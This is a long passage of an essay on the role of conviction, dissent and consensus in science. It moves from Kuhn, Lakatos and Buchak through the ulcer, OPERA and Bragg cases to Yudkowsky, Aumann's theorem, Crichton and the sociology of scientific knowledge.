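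The historian Mary Jo Nye (2016), in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, recounts that Thomas Kuhn took from Polanyi the idea that apprenticeship is important, but thought Polanyi put too much weight on the individual. Kuhn wanted to know how commitment works in a whole community. In a 1961 lecture, "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", he argued that this commitment begins in education. Science students learn from textbooks full of solved problems, and their teachers neither invite nor equip them to evaluate the tradition behind the solutions. The students come away with what Kuhn called a paradigm, a shared body of theory, technique and model solutions.

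A paradigm gives researchers the confidence to do slow, specialised work. They expect their problems to have solutions, as people doing a jigsaw do, and when a result doesn't fit they suspect their own work before they doubt the paradigm. Kuhn also thought that commitment to a paradigm eventually exposes its faults, because people with exact expectations notice when nature departs from them.

Kuhn's word "dogma" caused him trouble because critics took him to mean that scientists stop thinking. The philosopher Samuel Schindler reports in *Normal Science* that Kuhn later refused to let anyone reprint the lecture. When the organisers of a 1965 colloquium in London planned a session with "Dogma" in its title, Kuhn agreed to take part only if they changed it. Schindler argues that the scientists Kuhn described were not dogmatic. They kept a paradigm because it had already solved problems that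 its rivals could not, and they worried about its failures. Astronomers, for example, knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and they tried hard to explain why. If Schindler is right, ordinary research supports the case for conviction less than Kuhn's language suggests, because scientists' commitment rests on evidence they already have.

New paradigms are a better case for faith, since they have no such record. According to Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's, and it barely improved predictions of planetary positions until Kepler reworked it. The telescopic discoveries that won it many converts came sixty years after Copernicus died. Its first supporters had to choose it for its promise, and Kuhn wrote that "a decision of that kind can only be made on faith". Without them, nobody would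 have developed the theory far enough to produce the arguments that later persuaded everyone else.

Kuhn compared the change from one paradigm to another to a religious conversion, because no proof can force it, but he still thought evidence mattered. When Augustin Fresnel proposed that light is a wave, his opponent Siméon Poisson showed that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. An experiment showed that the spot exists, and French resistance to the theory collapsed.

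His argument from Copernicus has a weakness that he partly admitted. He noted that people who abandon a tradition for aesthetic reasons often turn out to have been misled, and histories of science seldom dwell on them. Nye adds that later historians have found little sign of sudden conversions. Chemists in Lavoisier's time went on using old methods and terms alongside his new ones, and two rival twentieth-century theories of the chemical bond proved complementary. Researchers who can use two theories at once do not need to convert to either.

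### Protecting a young idea

The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos looked for a middle position between Kuhn and Popper. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), which collects the papers of the London colloquium, includes one in which he described science as a competition between research programmes. Each programme has a "hard core" of central claims that its members agree not to give up. They surround it with a "protective belt" of other assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. Duhem had pointed out that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong, and Lakatos proposed that researchers decide in advance where to look.

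Two episodes from astronomy show the strength and the danger of this policy. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept Newton's laws and suspected that there was another planet. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where it must be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. When Mercury strayed as well, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, closer to the Sun. Nobody ever confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a theory that replaced Newton's.

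Lakatos called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to successful new predictions, as with Neptune, and degenerating if they only patch up failures. He allowed researchers to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its record, though he thought editors and foundations could reasonably refuse to publish or fund their work. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit this standard never requires anyone to abandon a programme.

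Popper conceded in the same volume that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play" because people who yield to criticism too easily never find out how strong a theory is. Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, replies that a rule against accepting refutations too quickly would serve the same purpose without dogma. He also thinks Kuhn and Popper were both wrong to ask how every scientist should behave, because a community can include some people who defend a theory and others who attack it. Researchers have used formal models of stubborn scientists to try to work out how many of each a community needs.

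Buchak argues that individuals have a reason to be steadfast because some worthwhile projects are long and risky, and a person who reconsiders after every piece of bad news may never finish one. In *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*, she adds that it is sometimes rationally required, not just allowed, to stop looking for evidence and act. Her argument depends on attitudes to risk, which a hypothetical choice for Moreau can illustrate.

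Suppose that five years' work on manganese is worth 100 to Moreau if the effect is real and nothing if it is not, while a safe topic is worth 40 either way. Her credence in the effect is 0.8. She could wait for the result from Osaka, which she thinks is equally likely to show the effect or not. She would become certain if it did, and her credence would fall to 0.6 if it did not.

Standard decision theory multiplies each payoff by its probability. Manganese is worth 80 now and would still be worth 60 after bad news, so Moreau should choose it whatever Osaka reports. On Buchak's theory, a cautious person may reasonably give less weight to the chance of doing well. If Moreau squares that chance, committing now is worth 0.64 × 100, or 64. After bad news manganese would be worth only 36, and she would switch to the safe topic. Waiting therefore gives her a guaranteed 40 and an even chance of 60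 more, which is worth 40 + 0.25 × 60, or 55. By her own standards, she does better to commit now and stay with manganese whatever Osaka reports.

Many decision theorists would say that squaring the probabilities is the mistake, because it leads Moreau to make a plan she will want to abandon when bad news comes. Even if Buchak is right, the argument applies only to Moreau's own choice of project.

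### Stomach ulcers

Defenders of conviction most often cite Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor. For much of the twentieth century doctors blamed stomach and duodenal ulcers on too much acid, made worse by stress. A few investigators had seen spiral bacteria in the stomach, but in 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer seemed to settle the matter when he took biopsies from 1,180 patients and found no such bacteria. He suggested that earlier investigators had seen organisms from the mouth.

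Palmer used a standard stain that shows these bacteria poorly, while a silver stain makes them stand out. He assumed that he would see the bacteria if they were there. If the stain hid them, he would have seen nothing whether or not they were there, so his result would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The size of his sample didn't help, because every slide had the same fault.

In 2021 Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann searched the ulcer literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory. Historians often say that the paper killed the theory for a generation, but if this finding is right, hardly anyone was working on it when Palmer's flawed study appeared.

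In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in a biopsy from an inflamed stomach, and he kept finding them using a silver stain. Marshall, a trainee who needed a research project, joined him in 1981. In 1982 they studied 100 consecutive patients who had come for a stomach examination. They could not grow the bacteria until the Easter holiday, when laboratory staff left some dishes in the incubator several days longer than usual and colonies appeared. The bacteria, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, were present in 58 of the patients, including all 13 who had duodenal ulcers.

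Marshall was soon sure that the bacteria caused ulcers, but most specialists were not. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia turned down his report for its 1983 meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 it received. The American microbiologist Martin Blaser heard him speak that year and thought the claim preposterous. The sceptics had good reasons. Many people carried the bacteria and had no ulcer, and the bacteria might have settled in stomachs that were already inflamed.

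In 1984 Marshall tried to answer the second objection. He had a colleague confirm that his own stomach was healthy, then drank a culture of the bacteria. He fell ill within days, and a biopsy on the tenth day showed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, which had largely cleared up by the fourteenth day. The experiment showed that the bacteria could inflame a healthy stomach, but it involved one man, who knew what he had drunk and never developed an ulcer.

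Treatment trials gave doctors stronger evidence. Drugs that reduce acid had to be taken indefinitely, but if the bacteria caused ulcers, killing them should stop ulcers from returning. In a trial that Marshall, Warren and their colleagues published in 1988, ulcers came back within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who no longer did. Other groups then tested the idea. In 1993 Enno Hentschel and his colleagues in Vienna reported a trial of 104 patients with recurring duodenal ulcers. All of them received an acid-reducing drug, and half also received antibiotics. A year later, ulcers had returned in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the others.

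In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that ulcer patients infected with Helicobacter pylori need antibiotics as well as acid-reducing drugs. It did not recommend antibiotics for infected people who had indigestion but no ulcer, because the evidence for treating them was still weak. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

Marshall's conviction probably brought this result forward. He kept applying, travelling and arguing when a less certain person might have returned to ordinary hospital work, and his self-infection drew attention that a cautious paper would not have. But the sceptics changed their minds because of evidence that people who disliked him could check, much of it from other hospitals. His certainty was not itself evidence, since advocates of cold fusion had been just as certain. The physician Kimball Atwood argued in 2004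 that the story of a hero ignored by the establishment is largely a myth, because specialists began testing the claim almost at once and accepted it after about ten years, roughly the time the trials took.

### Working on an idea without believing it

Marshall took up the bacteria because he needed a project, and he became a believer later. Critics of the case for conviction think science requires only that researchers be willing to pursue an idea, meaning to work on it because it is promising, whether or not it is probably true. A scientist who gives a neglected theory a 10% chance of being true can have an excellent reason to spend a year on it if success would matter enough. Even Clifford wrote that we often have a duty to act on probabilities that do not justify belief, because acting on them is how we get the evidence that may justify belief later.

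Pursuit in this sense seems to cover Kuhn's first Copernicans, who needed only to think the system worth developing. It also covers Lakatos's hard core, since members of a programme decide not to challenge certain claims and need not believe them. Rowbottom makes a similar point about Kuhn's puzzle-solvers. A scientist can ask what would follow if a paradigm were correct without believing that it is, and she may do so only to build a reputation.

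The philosopher Will Fleisher describes an attitude between pursuit and belief, which he calls endorsement. A scientist who endorses a theory defends it in argument, uses it as a premise and plans her research around it. She can do this while doubting that the theory is true, and her reasons may include benefits to the field, such as having someone develop a neglected view. She can also keep endorsing the theory after setbacks that would lower her credence in it, which gives her the steadfastness that Lakatos and Buchak wanted.

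In an 1898 lecture Peirce went further and said that belief "has no place in science at all". By full belief he meant willingness to act on a proposition in a crisis, and he said pure science has nothing to do with action. In his view, scientists keep a list of propositions that no competent person currently disputes, and should be glad to strike one off when experience refutes it. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, which described science as a method of settling belief. In *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, the philosopher Christopher Hookway notes that Peirce held the view for only a few years and may have been reacting against James.

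According to Hookway, Peirce worries mainly about scientists who have something to lose if a theory turns out false, such as a microbiologist who puts his savings into a business based on his own discovery. Hookway thinks the danger is small, because as long as some of the microbiologist's colleagues have not invested, they can still test the discovery. Peirce's distinction also needs care in medicine. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics act on a proposition in exactly the way he reserved for full belief, and they cannot reasonably wait until nobody disputes it.

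Those who favour conviction can answer that people struggle to commit to a theory without believing it. The sociologist Ian Mitroff found that scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks often thought strong commitment useful, and few people would drink a flask of bacteria for a theory they merely found promising. This may be true of some people, and it is a reason to tolerate believers in research, but it gives nobody else a reason to share their belief.

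### Publishing without belief

If researchers can work on a claim without believing it, perhaps they can also publish it without believing it. Alexandra Plakias defended this view for philosophy in a 2019 paper, *Publishing without belief*, arguing that a paper can help a debate whether or not its author accepts the conclusion. Dang and Bright (2021) defend a similar view for science in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*. Their argument covers what scientists tell each other in journals and at conferences, and they hold advice to governments and the public to a stricter standard.

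The main example is the British physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 to 1912 Bragg argued in print that X-rays and gamma rays consisted of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most physicists thought the rays were pulses in the ether, and Charles Barkla's experiments supported this view. In 1908 Bragg wrote to *Nature* of "experimental proof" that gamma rays were material. Two years later, he told a colleague privately that his theory was only the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". In 1912 an experiment with crystals showed that X-rays diffract like waves, which ruled out his theory.

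Dang and Bright think that Bragg behaved properly and that physics gained from it. He had worked with high-energy rays, which pass on their energy as particles would, while Barkla had used lower-energy rays, which behave more like waves. Because both men published and disagreed, physicists learned that the energy of the rays matters. At most one of them could have been right, so a rule against publishing falsehoods would have kept useful work from being published.

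Dang and Bright reject a rule that authors must believe their conclusions for a different reason. A scientist who learns how often findings in her field turn out to be wrong should doubt her own. If journals accepted only papers whose authors were sure of them, she could publish only by staying ignorant of that error rate or by thinking herself an exception to it. Dang and Bright propose instead that a conclusion should be one that would be justified if the author's only evidence were her own properly conducted study and the earlier work her field expects her to take into account. Under this rule, an author may report a result that the total evidence counts against.

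The letter is weaker evidence about Bragg's beliefs than they suggest, since someone can be unsure of a theory and still think it more likely than its rivals. But their conclusion follows from the case for organised criticism. An author's certainty should not persuade anyone, so readers lose nothing when she lacks it, unless she withholds specific reasons for doubt, such as distrust of an instrument.

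### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration published a result that many of its physicists thought was probably wrong. Their detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, caught neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, sent 730 kilometres from the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to make the trip, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner. The team had timed about 16,000 neutrinos over three years and put the statistical significance at six standard deviations, which means chance alone would produce such a result about once in a billion tries.

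The physicists doubted the result because a hidden timing error was a more likely explanation than either chance or faster-than-light neutrinos. If one complicated timing measurement in a hundred hides an error of this size, and the probability that neutrinos travel faster than light is one in a million, the hidden error is 10,000 times more probable. Counting more neutrinos would not change that, because both explanations predict the same early arrival. There was also evidence against the result from a supernova seen in 1987, whose neutrinos reached Earth within hours of its light after a journey of about 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years early.

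After months of failing to find a mistake, the team reported the measurement, offered no theory to explain it and asked other physicists to check it. Some members refused to sign the paper. CERN then sent much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which ruled out one suspected source of error, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. In February 2012 the team disclosed that a badly connected fibre-optic cable had delayed a timing signal, which made the neutrinos look too fast. A second fault, in a clock, had the opposite effect. ICARUS, another experiment under the same mountain, measured a speed consistent with that of light, and OPERA's corrected result agreed.

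This was a qualified success for publishing without belief. Outsiders supplied strong arguments that the result had to be wrong and an independent measurement that contradicted it. But the team itself found the cable problem, and might have done so without announcing the result first. Many of its members thought their leaders had gone public too soon. The experiment's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned in March 2012 after a divided vote of no confidence.

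The strongest complaint about publishing this way is that it misleads readers. In Sandwalk's *Philosophers argue that scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed* (2021), a scientist who writes about biology complained that Dang and Bright were excusing scientists from standards that scientists had thought essential. Dang and Bright acknowledge part of the problem in an article for Nautilus, where they observe that people expect published findings to be true and researchers to believe them. They answer that readers should not treat a journal paper as advice to the public. That is hard to arrange when journalists, patients and officials read the same papers as specialists, often on the day they appear. CERN announced the neutrino result in a press release and a public webcast, and newspapers around the world asked whether Einstein had been wrong.

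Even so, anyone who read OPERA's paper could see that its authors suspected an error. Bragg's readers in 1908 had no access to the reservations he later put in a private letter. The complaint is therefore stronger against Bragg than against OPERA, and an author can answer most of it by printing her doubts next to her result.

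## The case for the individual reasoner

William Bragg and the OPERA physicists published claims that they doubted. Conversely, a researcher sometimes has good evidence for something her field does not yet accept. Some writers hold that if she has weighed the evidence carefully, she may be right to be confident years before her colleagues are. In their view, evidence makes a belief reasonable, and other people's agreement matters only so far as it is itself evidence.

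The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this view in a series of blog essays in 2007 and 2008. He also thinks that most people, scientists included, weigh evidence badly, and he explains many of the rules of science as precautions against that.

### Evidence a court would refuse

In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines that a police commissioner tells a friend in confidence that a man called Wulky Wilkinsen runs the city's crime. The friend would be a fool to insult Wilkinsen after that, so the remark is strong evidence. But no court would jail Wilkinsen on the remark alone. If courts did accept a commissioner's word, the power would attract corrupt people, and in time the courts would convict more innocent people and fewer guilty ones.

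Courts admit only some kinds of evidence, and Yudkowsky thinks scientists do the same. Scientists want a pool of especially reliable beliefs, so they admit only general claims that anyone can test by running a new experiment. He calls anything that should change a reasonable person's credence "rational evidence", whether or not a court or journal would accept it. If he tells his readers he is wearing white socks, they have good reason to believe him, but they cannot run an experiment to check.

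Yudkowsky's definition of scientific knowledge is too narrow for much of science. It would class the claim that Africa and South America were once joined as history rather than science, because that happened only once. He accepts that any such definition is a practical choice. The distinction between what should persuade one person and what should persuade a field does not depend on the definition.

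In an invented case, an ornithologist without a camera gets a clear, half-minute view of a bird in a remote valley where most of her colleagues think the species has died out. Before the trip, she put the odds that it survived there at 1 to 20. She judges that such a sighting is 100 times as likely if the species is there than if it is not. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 100 to 20, or 5 to 1, which is a credence of about 83%.

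Her colleagues also start at 1 to 20, but they did not see the bird and have only her report. If hopeful birdwatchers report lost species about as often where the birds have gone as where they survive, the report has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and her colleagues rightly stay at 1 to 20. If they know that she is careful, they might give her report a ratio of 4 and move to 1 to 5. Either way they still disagree widely with her, though nobody has made a mistake. To bring them closer to her view, she needs evidence they can judge for themselves, such as a photograph or a feather.

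The weak point is the number 100, because it depends on her own estimate of how rarely she is fooled. Suppose she would have a sighting like this on 80% of trips to a valley where the bird lives. A ratio of 100 then means she would have a mistaken one on only 0.8% of trips to a valley without it. If the true figure is 8%, the ratio is 10 and her odds should be 1 to 2. She can't find the true figure by consulting her memory again, but a colleague could, by testing how often she confuses similar birds in poor light.

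### Rules for people who fool themselves

Yudkowsky thinks science exists because people don't update their credences correctly. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough* he writes that perfect Bayesians, who always would, would not need a social process of science. *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* compares the rules of science with a free market, which gets useful work out of selfish people without first making them unselfish. A scientist doesn't have to be impartial about her own theory. She wins by making a new prediction and getting a result that others can repeat, so even a stubborn scientist has a motive to run experiments that might prove her wrong. When researchers play academic politics or game their statistics, the system gets gradually worse but does not collapse.

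This is close to Michael Strevens's account of the iron rule, since both men think the rules of science exclude some good evidence on purpose. But Yudkowsky regards a likelihood ratio as objective, while Strevens thinks scientists must make educated guesses about which instruments and assumptions to trust, as astronomers did with Eddington's telescopes, so their reasoning is always partly subjective. If Strevens is right, two careful people could read the same photographs differently without either breaking a rule of probability.

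Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, restates the comparison with courts in *Science and speculation* (2026). She points out that the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus that it would. An ideal reasoner would have moved much faster. She argues that in return for the delay, people get a stock of facts they can agree on even if they started far apart. If one person starts at odds of 1 to 20 and another at 1 to 2,000, evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million takes them to 50,000 to 1 and 500 to 1, so both end up nearly certain.

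### Many worlds

Yudkowsky wanted an example in which the rules of science and probability theory give different answers, and in *The Dilemma* he chose a dispute about quantum mechanics. The theory describes a particle as a combination of several possible states, yet anyone who measures the particle finds only one. On the traditional account, measurement collapses the combination into a single state. On the many-worlds account, the combination never collapses, and every outcome happens in its own branch of the world.

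Experiments so far fit many worlds and collapse equally well, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1. By the ordinary rules of science, a new theory that makes no new prediction should not replace an established one. Yudkowsky thinks probability theory already favours many worlds because it has the higher prior probability. He relies on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that gives a higher prior probability to theories that can be written as shorter computer programs. Each extra binary digit in the program halves the probability, and he argues that collapse is an extra rule that makes the program longer.

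Yudkowsky states the case against his own view well. If physicists could replace a successful theory with one that merely seemed simpler and more elegant, others could add angels to every theory on the same grounds. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, and physicists dispute whether many worlds can account for the observed probabilities without an added rule. Yudkowsky chose this case because he thought it unusually clear, but its answer still depends on a prior that many informed physicists do not share.

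### Einstein's confidence

According to a well-known story, somebody asked Einstein what he would have done if the 1919 eclipse photographs had contradicted his theory. He replied, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that this reply was more reasonable than it sounds.

Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Picking the right theory out of 100 million candidates takes about 27 bits, because 2^27 is about 134 million. A test that a wrong theory passes only once in a million tries supplies about 20 bits, and roughly 100 wrong theories would still pass it. Einstein wrote down the correct equations, so he must already have had enough evidence to single them out. Yudkowsky says it would be an odd coincidence if Einstein had exactly enough evidence to find the theory but too little to be sure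 of it.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment that most theorists wrongly think they are right, so Einstein may just have been lucky. To use Yudkowsky's numbers, suppose the knowledge all physicists share narrows the field to about 100 theories, and 100 physicists each become convinced of a different one. One of them will be right, and later generations will remember only him, even though he had no better evidence than the others and should have given his theory only a 1% chance.

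Einstein already had evidence for his theory, because it had explained Mercury's orbit without any adjustable parameters. Any physicist who could follow the mathematics could check that calculation, so the evidence wasn't Einstein's alone. If the eclipse expeditions had brought back only the 18 blurred plates that favoured Newton, he would have been right to suspect the telescope, and so would anyone else who had checked his work on Mercury.

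Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends Yudkowsky against the charge of being anti-science, but he wrote in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015) that he often finds Yudkowsky "overconfident as heck".

### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must have the same credence in a claim, even if their evidence is quite different, if three conditions hold. They start with the same prior probabilities, they update by Bayes' rule, and their current credences in the claim are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both know the credences, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

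The proof starts from all the situations consistent with what is common knowledge between them. If her credence is 0.7, it must be 0.7 in every one of those situations, or it would not be common knowledge, so her average over them is also 0.7. If his credence is 0.4, his average is 0.4 by the same reasoning. But two people with the same prior must get the same average, so their credences cannot differ.

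For example, suppose the ornithologist has a colleague who also started at 1 to 20. He has searched the valley for weeks and found nothing, a result he judges one tenth as probable if the bird is there as if it isn't. His odds are now 1 to 200, and hers are 5 to 1. Once they share their odds, each can work out the strength of the other's evidence, because each knows where the other started. Her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100, and his has a ratio of one tenth. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both people multiply 1 to 20 by 100, divide by 10, and arrive at 1 to 2. In more complicated cases, they may have to exchange revised odds several times before they agree.

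Real disputes do not meet these conditions. Scientists start from different priors because they have different training and have seen different failures. They seldom state a credence, and what they say in public may not match what they think, as Bragg's letters show. Above all, each side suspects the other of weighing the evidence badly. The colleagues who stayed at 1 to 20 had no way to know that the ornithologist's 100 was sound. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only agreement, and two people who share a bad prior can agree on something false.

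The theorem still poses a problem for a confident dissenter. If she thinks her opponents are honest and about as able as she is, their disagreement is evidence against her view. To dismiss that evidence, she needs a reason to think they have reasoned worse than she has, and they may believe they have an equally good reason to think the same of her.

Yudkowsky uses Aumann himself to warn that knowing the mathematics does not make someone a reliable judge of everything. Aumann is an Orthodox Jew, and Yudkowsky thinks religious belief is a plain mistake. Yet when Aumann helped test whether the Torah contains hidden prophecies, he concluded that the project had failed to confirm them. Yudkowsky argues that even a brilliant theorist needs the experimental method.

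### The public case against consensus

The novelist Michael Crichton, who had trained as a doctor, brought the case for the individual to a much larger audience. In *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture at the California Institute of Technology, Crichton (2003) said that "the work of science has nothing whatever to do with consensus". Science, he said, "requires only one investigator who happens to be right", with results that others can reproduce.

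Crichton gave examples of doctors who were right while their profession was wrong. Alexander Gordon in 1795, Oliver Wendell Holmes in 1843 and Ignaz Semmelweis in 1849 all had evidence that the fever that killed many women after childbirth was contagious or preventable, but most doctors resisted it for decades. In the early twentieth century, American doctors blamed a germ for pellagra, a disease that was killing tens of thousands of poor people. Joseph Goldberger showed that a poor diet could cause it. He and his volunteers also injected themselves with patients' blood and swallowed scabs from their rashes, and none of them caught it. Crichton added that nobody appeals to a consensus that E = mc², and concluded that people appeal to consensus only when the science is weak.

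Crichton was right that agreement does not make a claim true. But he also said that science needs only one investigator who "happens to be" right, and nobody can tell who that is until others have checked. His condition that results be reproducible also depends on other people. Skeptical Science's *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'*, a rebuttal on a climate science website, objects that he never defined consensus. People also appeal to consensus when the science is strong and outsiders dispute it, as they do over vaccines.

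Crichton's record as a dissenter was mixed. In the same lecture, he called the case against second-hand smoke a superstition. Three years later, the US Surgeon General reviewed the evidence and concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and heart disease in people who have never smoked.

The physicist Steven Koonin and the physician Scott Atlas make a related complaint in *Covid, Climate and the 'Consensus Trap'* (2026), a newspaper article summarising "The Consensus Trap", a Hoover Institution paper they wrote with Terrence Keeley. They describe a sequence in which officials present the output of untested models as fact, institutions and the press play down the uncertainty, and critics then face punishment for dissent. They see this pattern in the 2008 financial crisis, the Covid lockdowns and the policy of cutting carbon emissions quickly. In 2005, for example, the economist Raghuram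 Rajan warned that the financial system could crack, and Lawrence Summers called his premise "slightly Luddite".

Koonin and Atlas's three cases are a poor test of scientific consensus. The people who trusted subprime mortgages were largely bankers, regulators and rating agencies, and economists had not reached a consensus on the question after studying it. Whether to close schools in 2020 depended on how people weighed the harms as well as on facts about the virus. Koonin and Atlas accept the central claim of climate science, that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but dispute forecasts of catastrophe and the policies based on them. Atlas is also defending his own advice to the White House in 2020.

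Koonin and Atlas's complaint about punishing critics is stronger, and it would hold even if the critics were wrong. Some of their remedies would also make sense in that case, including a moderated forum for challenges to published papers and public reviews of how earlier projections turned out. These would give a field more organised criticism, which suggests that Koonin and Atlas object mainly to agreement declared before the criticism has happened.

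### Ten mavericks

In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, Alexander checked the first ten names on a widely shared list of scientists whose colleagues had supposedly ridiculed them before they were proved right.

Two of the stories held up. For decades, geologists scorned J Harlen Bretz for saying that a gigantic flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington, and astronomers long ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about the role of electrically charged gas in space. Alexander gave half a point each to Ernst Chladni, who argued that meteorites were real, and to Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, whose work on collapsing stars Eddington attacked in 1935. Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli privately took Chandrasekhar's side, and he went on to a distinguished career.

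Alexander gave the other six cases no credit. According to the list, Arrhenius barely got a degree for his theory that dissolved salts split into charged particles. His examiners were unimpressed, but he sent the work to leading chemists, and Wilhelm Ostwald travelled to Uppsala to recruit him. Alexander found no sign of the bitter opposition that Christian Doppler supposedly met, and the list's own compiler admitted that nobody had ridiculed James Watson and Francis Crick. By Alexander's count, about a third of the cases fitted, and most fields accepted the new ideas within about ten years.

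This was a quick check by one blogger, who relied partly on short biographies. But someone had chosen those names to show how badly scientists treat original minds, and most of the stories still failed the check. Most people who reject a well-tested consensus are wrong, but the list includes only those who turned out to be right, so it cannot show how often dissenters are right. That would require also counting people like the advocates of cold fusion and the far larger number of dissenters whose names nobody recorded.

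Alexander once shared such lists himself. He changed his mind after repeatedly finding that he had mistaken the views of journalists or textbook writers for those of researchers. For instance, he had believed that scientists were ignoring failures to replicate published results, until he saw a poll in *Nature* in which 90% of them said there was a crisis. He acknowledges that he may be picking out the experts who agree with him and calling them the consensus. He also warns that demands to respect consensus can silence people who are right, and advises anyone with a hunch against it to keep working on the hunch, which does not require being sure of it.

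### The word itself

Some defenders of mainstream science have also come to dislike the word "consensus". The anthropologist John Hawks describes the dispute in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*. In a 2025 editorial, Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, argued that the public hears "consensus" as the result of an opinion poll, which opponents can discredit by finding a few scientists who disagree. He wrote that scientists instead use the word for a process in which independent lines of evidence lead to the same conclusion, and he proposed calling this "convergence of evidence".

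The new phrase gives the evidence as the reason to believe a claim, which Crichton might have appreciated. Hawks doubts that it would help much, because researchers in one field often learn from the same advisers, apply to the same agencies and answer to the same reviewers, so their evidence may converge because they all chose similar tests. He prefers "consilience", the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's word for agreement between different kinds of evidence. Charles Darwin's case for evolution had this quality, because he drew on animal breeding, geology and the distribution of species, and people in those fields had not set out to support him.

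Hawks's standard is more demanding and clearer about what good evidence looks like, but with either phrase, someone still has to judge whether the lines of evidence are independent. A reader who cannot do that for geology or virology will still have to ask whether the people who can agree with one another.

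## The case that agreement is negotiated

In the 1970s a group of mostly British sociologists began to study how specialists come to agree, and concluded that evidence alone does not end a controversy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry Barnes, Steven Shapin and Harry Collins took Kuhn's emphasis on the scientific community further, arguing that social factors such as professional interests and political ideologies determine scientific judgement.

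The sociologists' argument starts from Duhem's point that a determined scientist can always blame the instruments. Yet controversies do end. The sociologists call this closure and explain it by whom scientists trust, whose skill they respect, how much status each side has and what each side could gain.

Andrew Pickering wrote that in the 1970s physicists accepted the weak neutral current, an interaction between subatomic particles, because "they could see how to ply their trade more profitably" in a world where it was real. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), written with Slobodan Perović, that overthrowing a theory sometimes creates more work than keeping it. If so, an interest in future work does not explain why physicists chose one side.

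### Explaining both sides in the same way

David Bloor, a philosopher at Edinburgh, thought it was a mistake to explain true and false beliefs differently, as people tend to do. They might say that geologists accepted continental drift because of the magnetic evidence, but had rejected it because they deferred to a mathematician. The lecture slides for *SOCI 325*, a course on the sociology of science, list four rules that Bloor set out in 1976. A sociologist of knowledge should look for the causes of beliefs, examine true and false beliefs alike, explain both by the same types of cause, and accept the same kind of explanation for sociology itself.

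The third rule, symmetry, is the most disputed. *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism* (Collins, 2014) illustrates it with the Mass. Many people in the south of Ireland believe the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, while many in the north believe the bread and wine only represent them. A sociologist explains both beliefs by upbringing. This leaves open who is right, since people can be brought up to hold true beliefs.

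Collins goes further than Bloor by recommending what he calls methodological relativism, a research rule under which sociologists should act as though the natural world has no effect on what people come to believe about it. He intends the rule to stop sociologists from siding with the eventual winners. In an interview with Briatte (2007), Bloor described relativism more modestly, as denying that scientific knowledge is ever absolute.

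In the invented yeast case, the Osaka group changed its mind after its cells survived the heat. An explanation that follows Collins's rule omits the cells, and so omits one of the causes of that change. Bloor's rules allow the sociologist to mention them, because Bloor expected other kinds of cause to work alongside social ones.

### Boyle's witnesses and Latour's allies

Shapin and the historian Simon Schaffer applied this approach to the beginnings of experimental science in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985). Around 1659 Robert Boyle acquired a pump that could draw most of the air out of a glass globe. Air pumps were rare, expensive and prone to leaks, so almost nobody could check his results independently.

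Boyle performed experiments in front of respectable people and named some of them in print. He also wrote very long reports, with engravings of the apparatus and accounts of failed trials, so that readers could picture the scene as if they had been there. Shapin and Schaffer call this virtual witnessing. Boyle asked readers to agree about what had happened in the glass globe of his air pump, and wrote much more tentatively about why it had happened.

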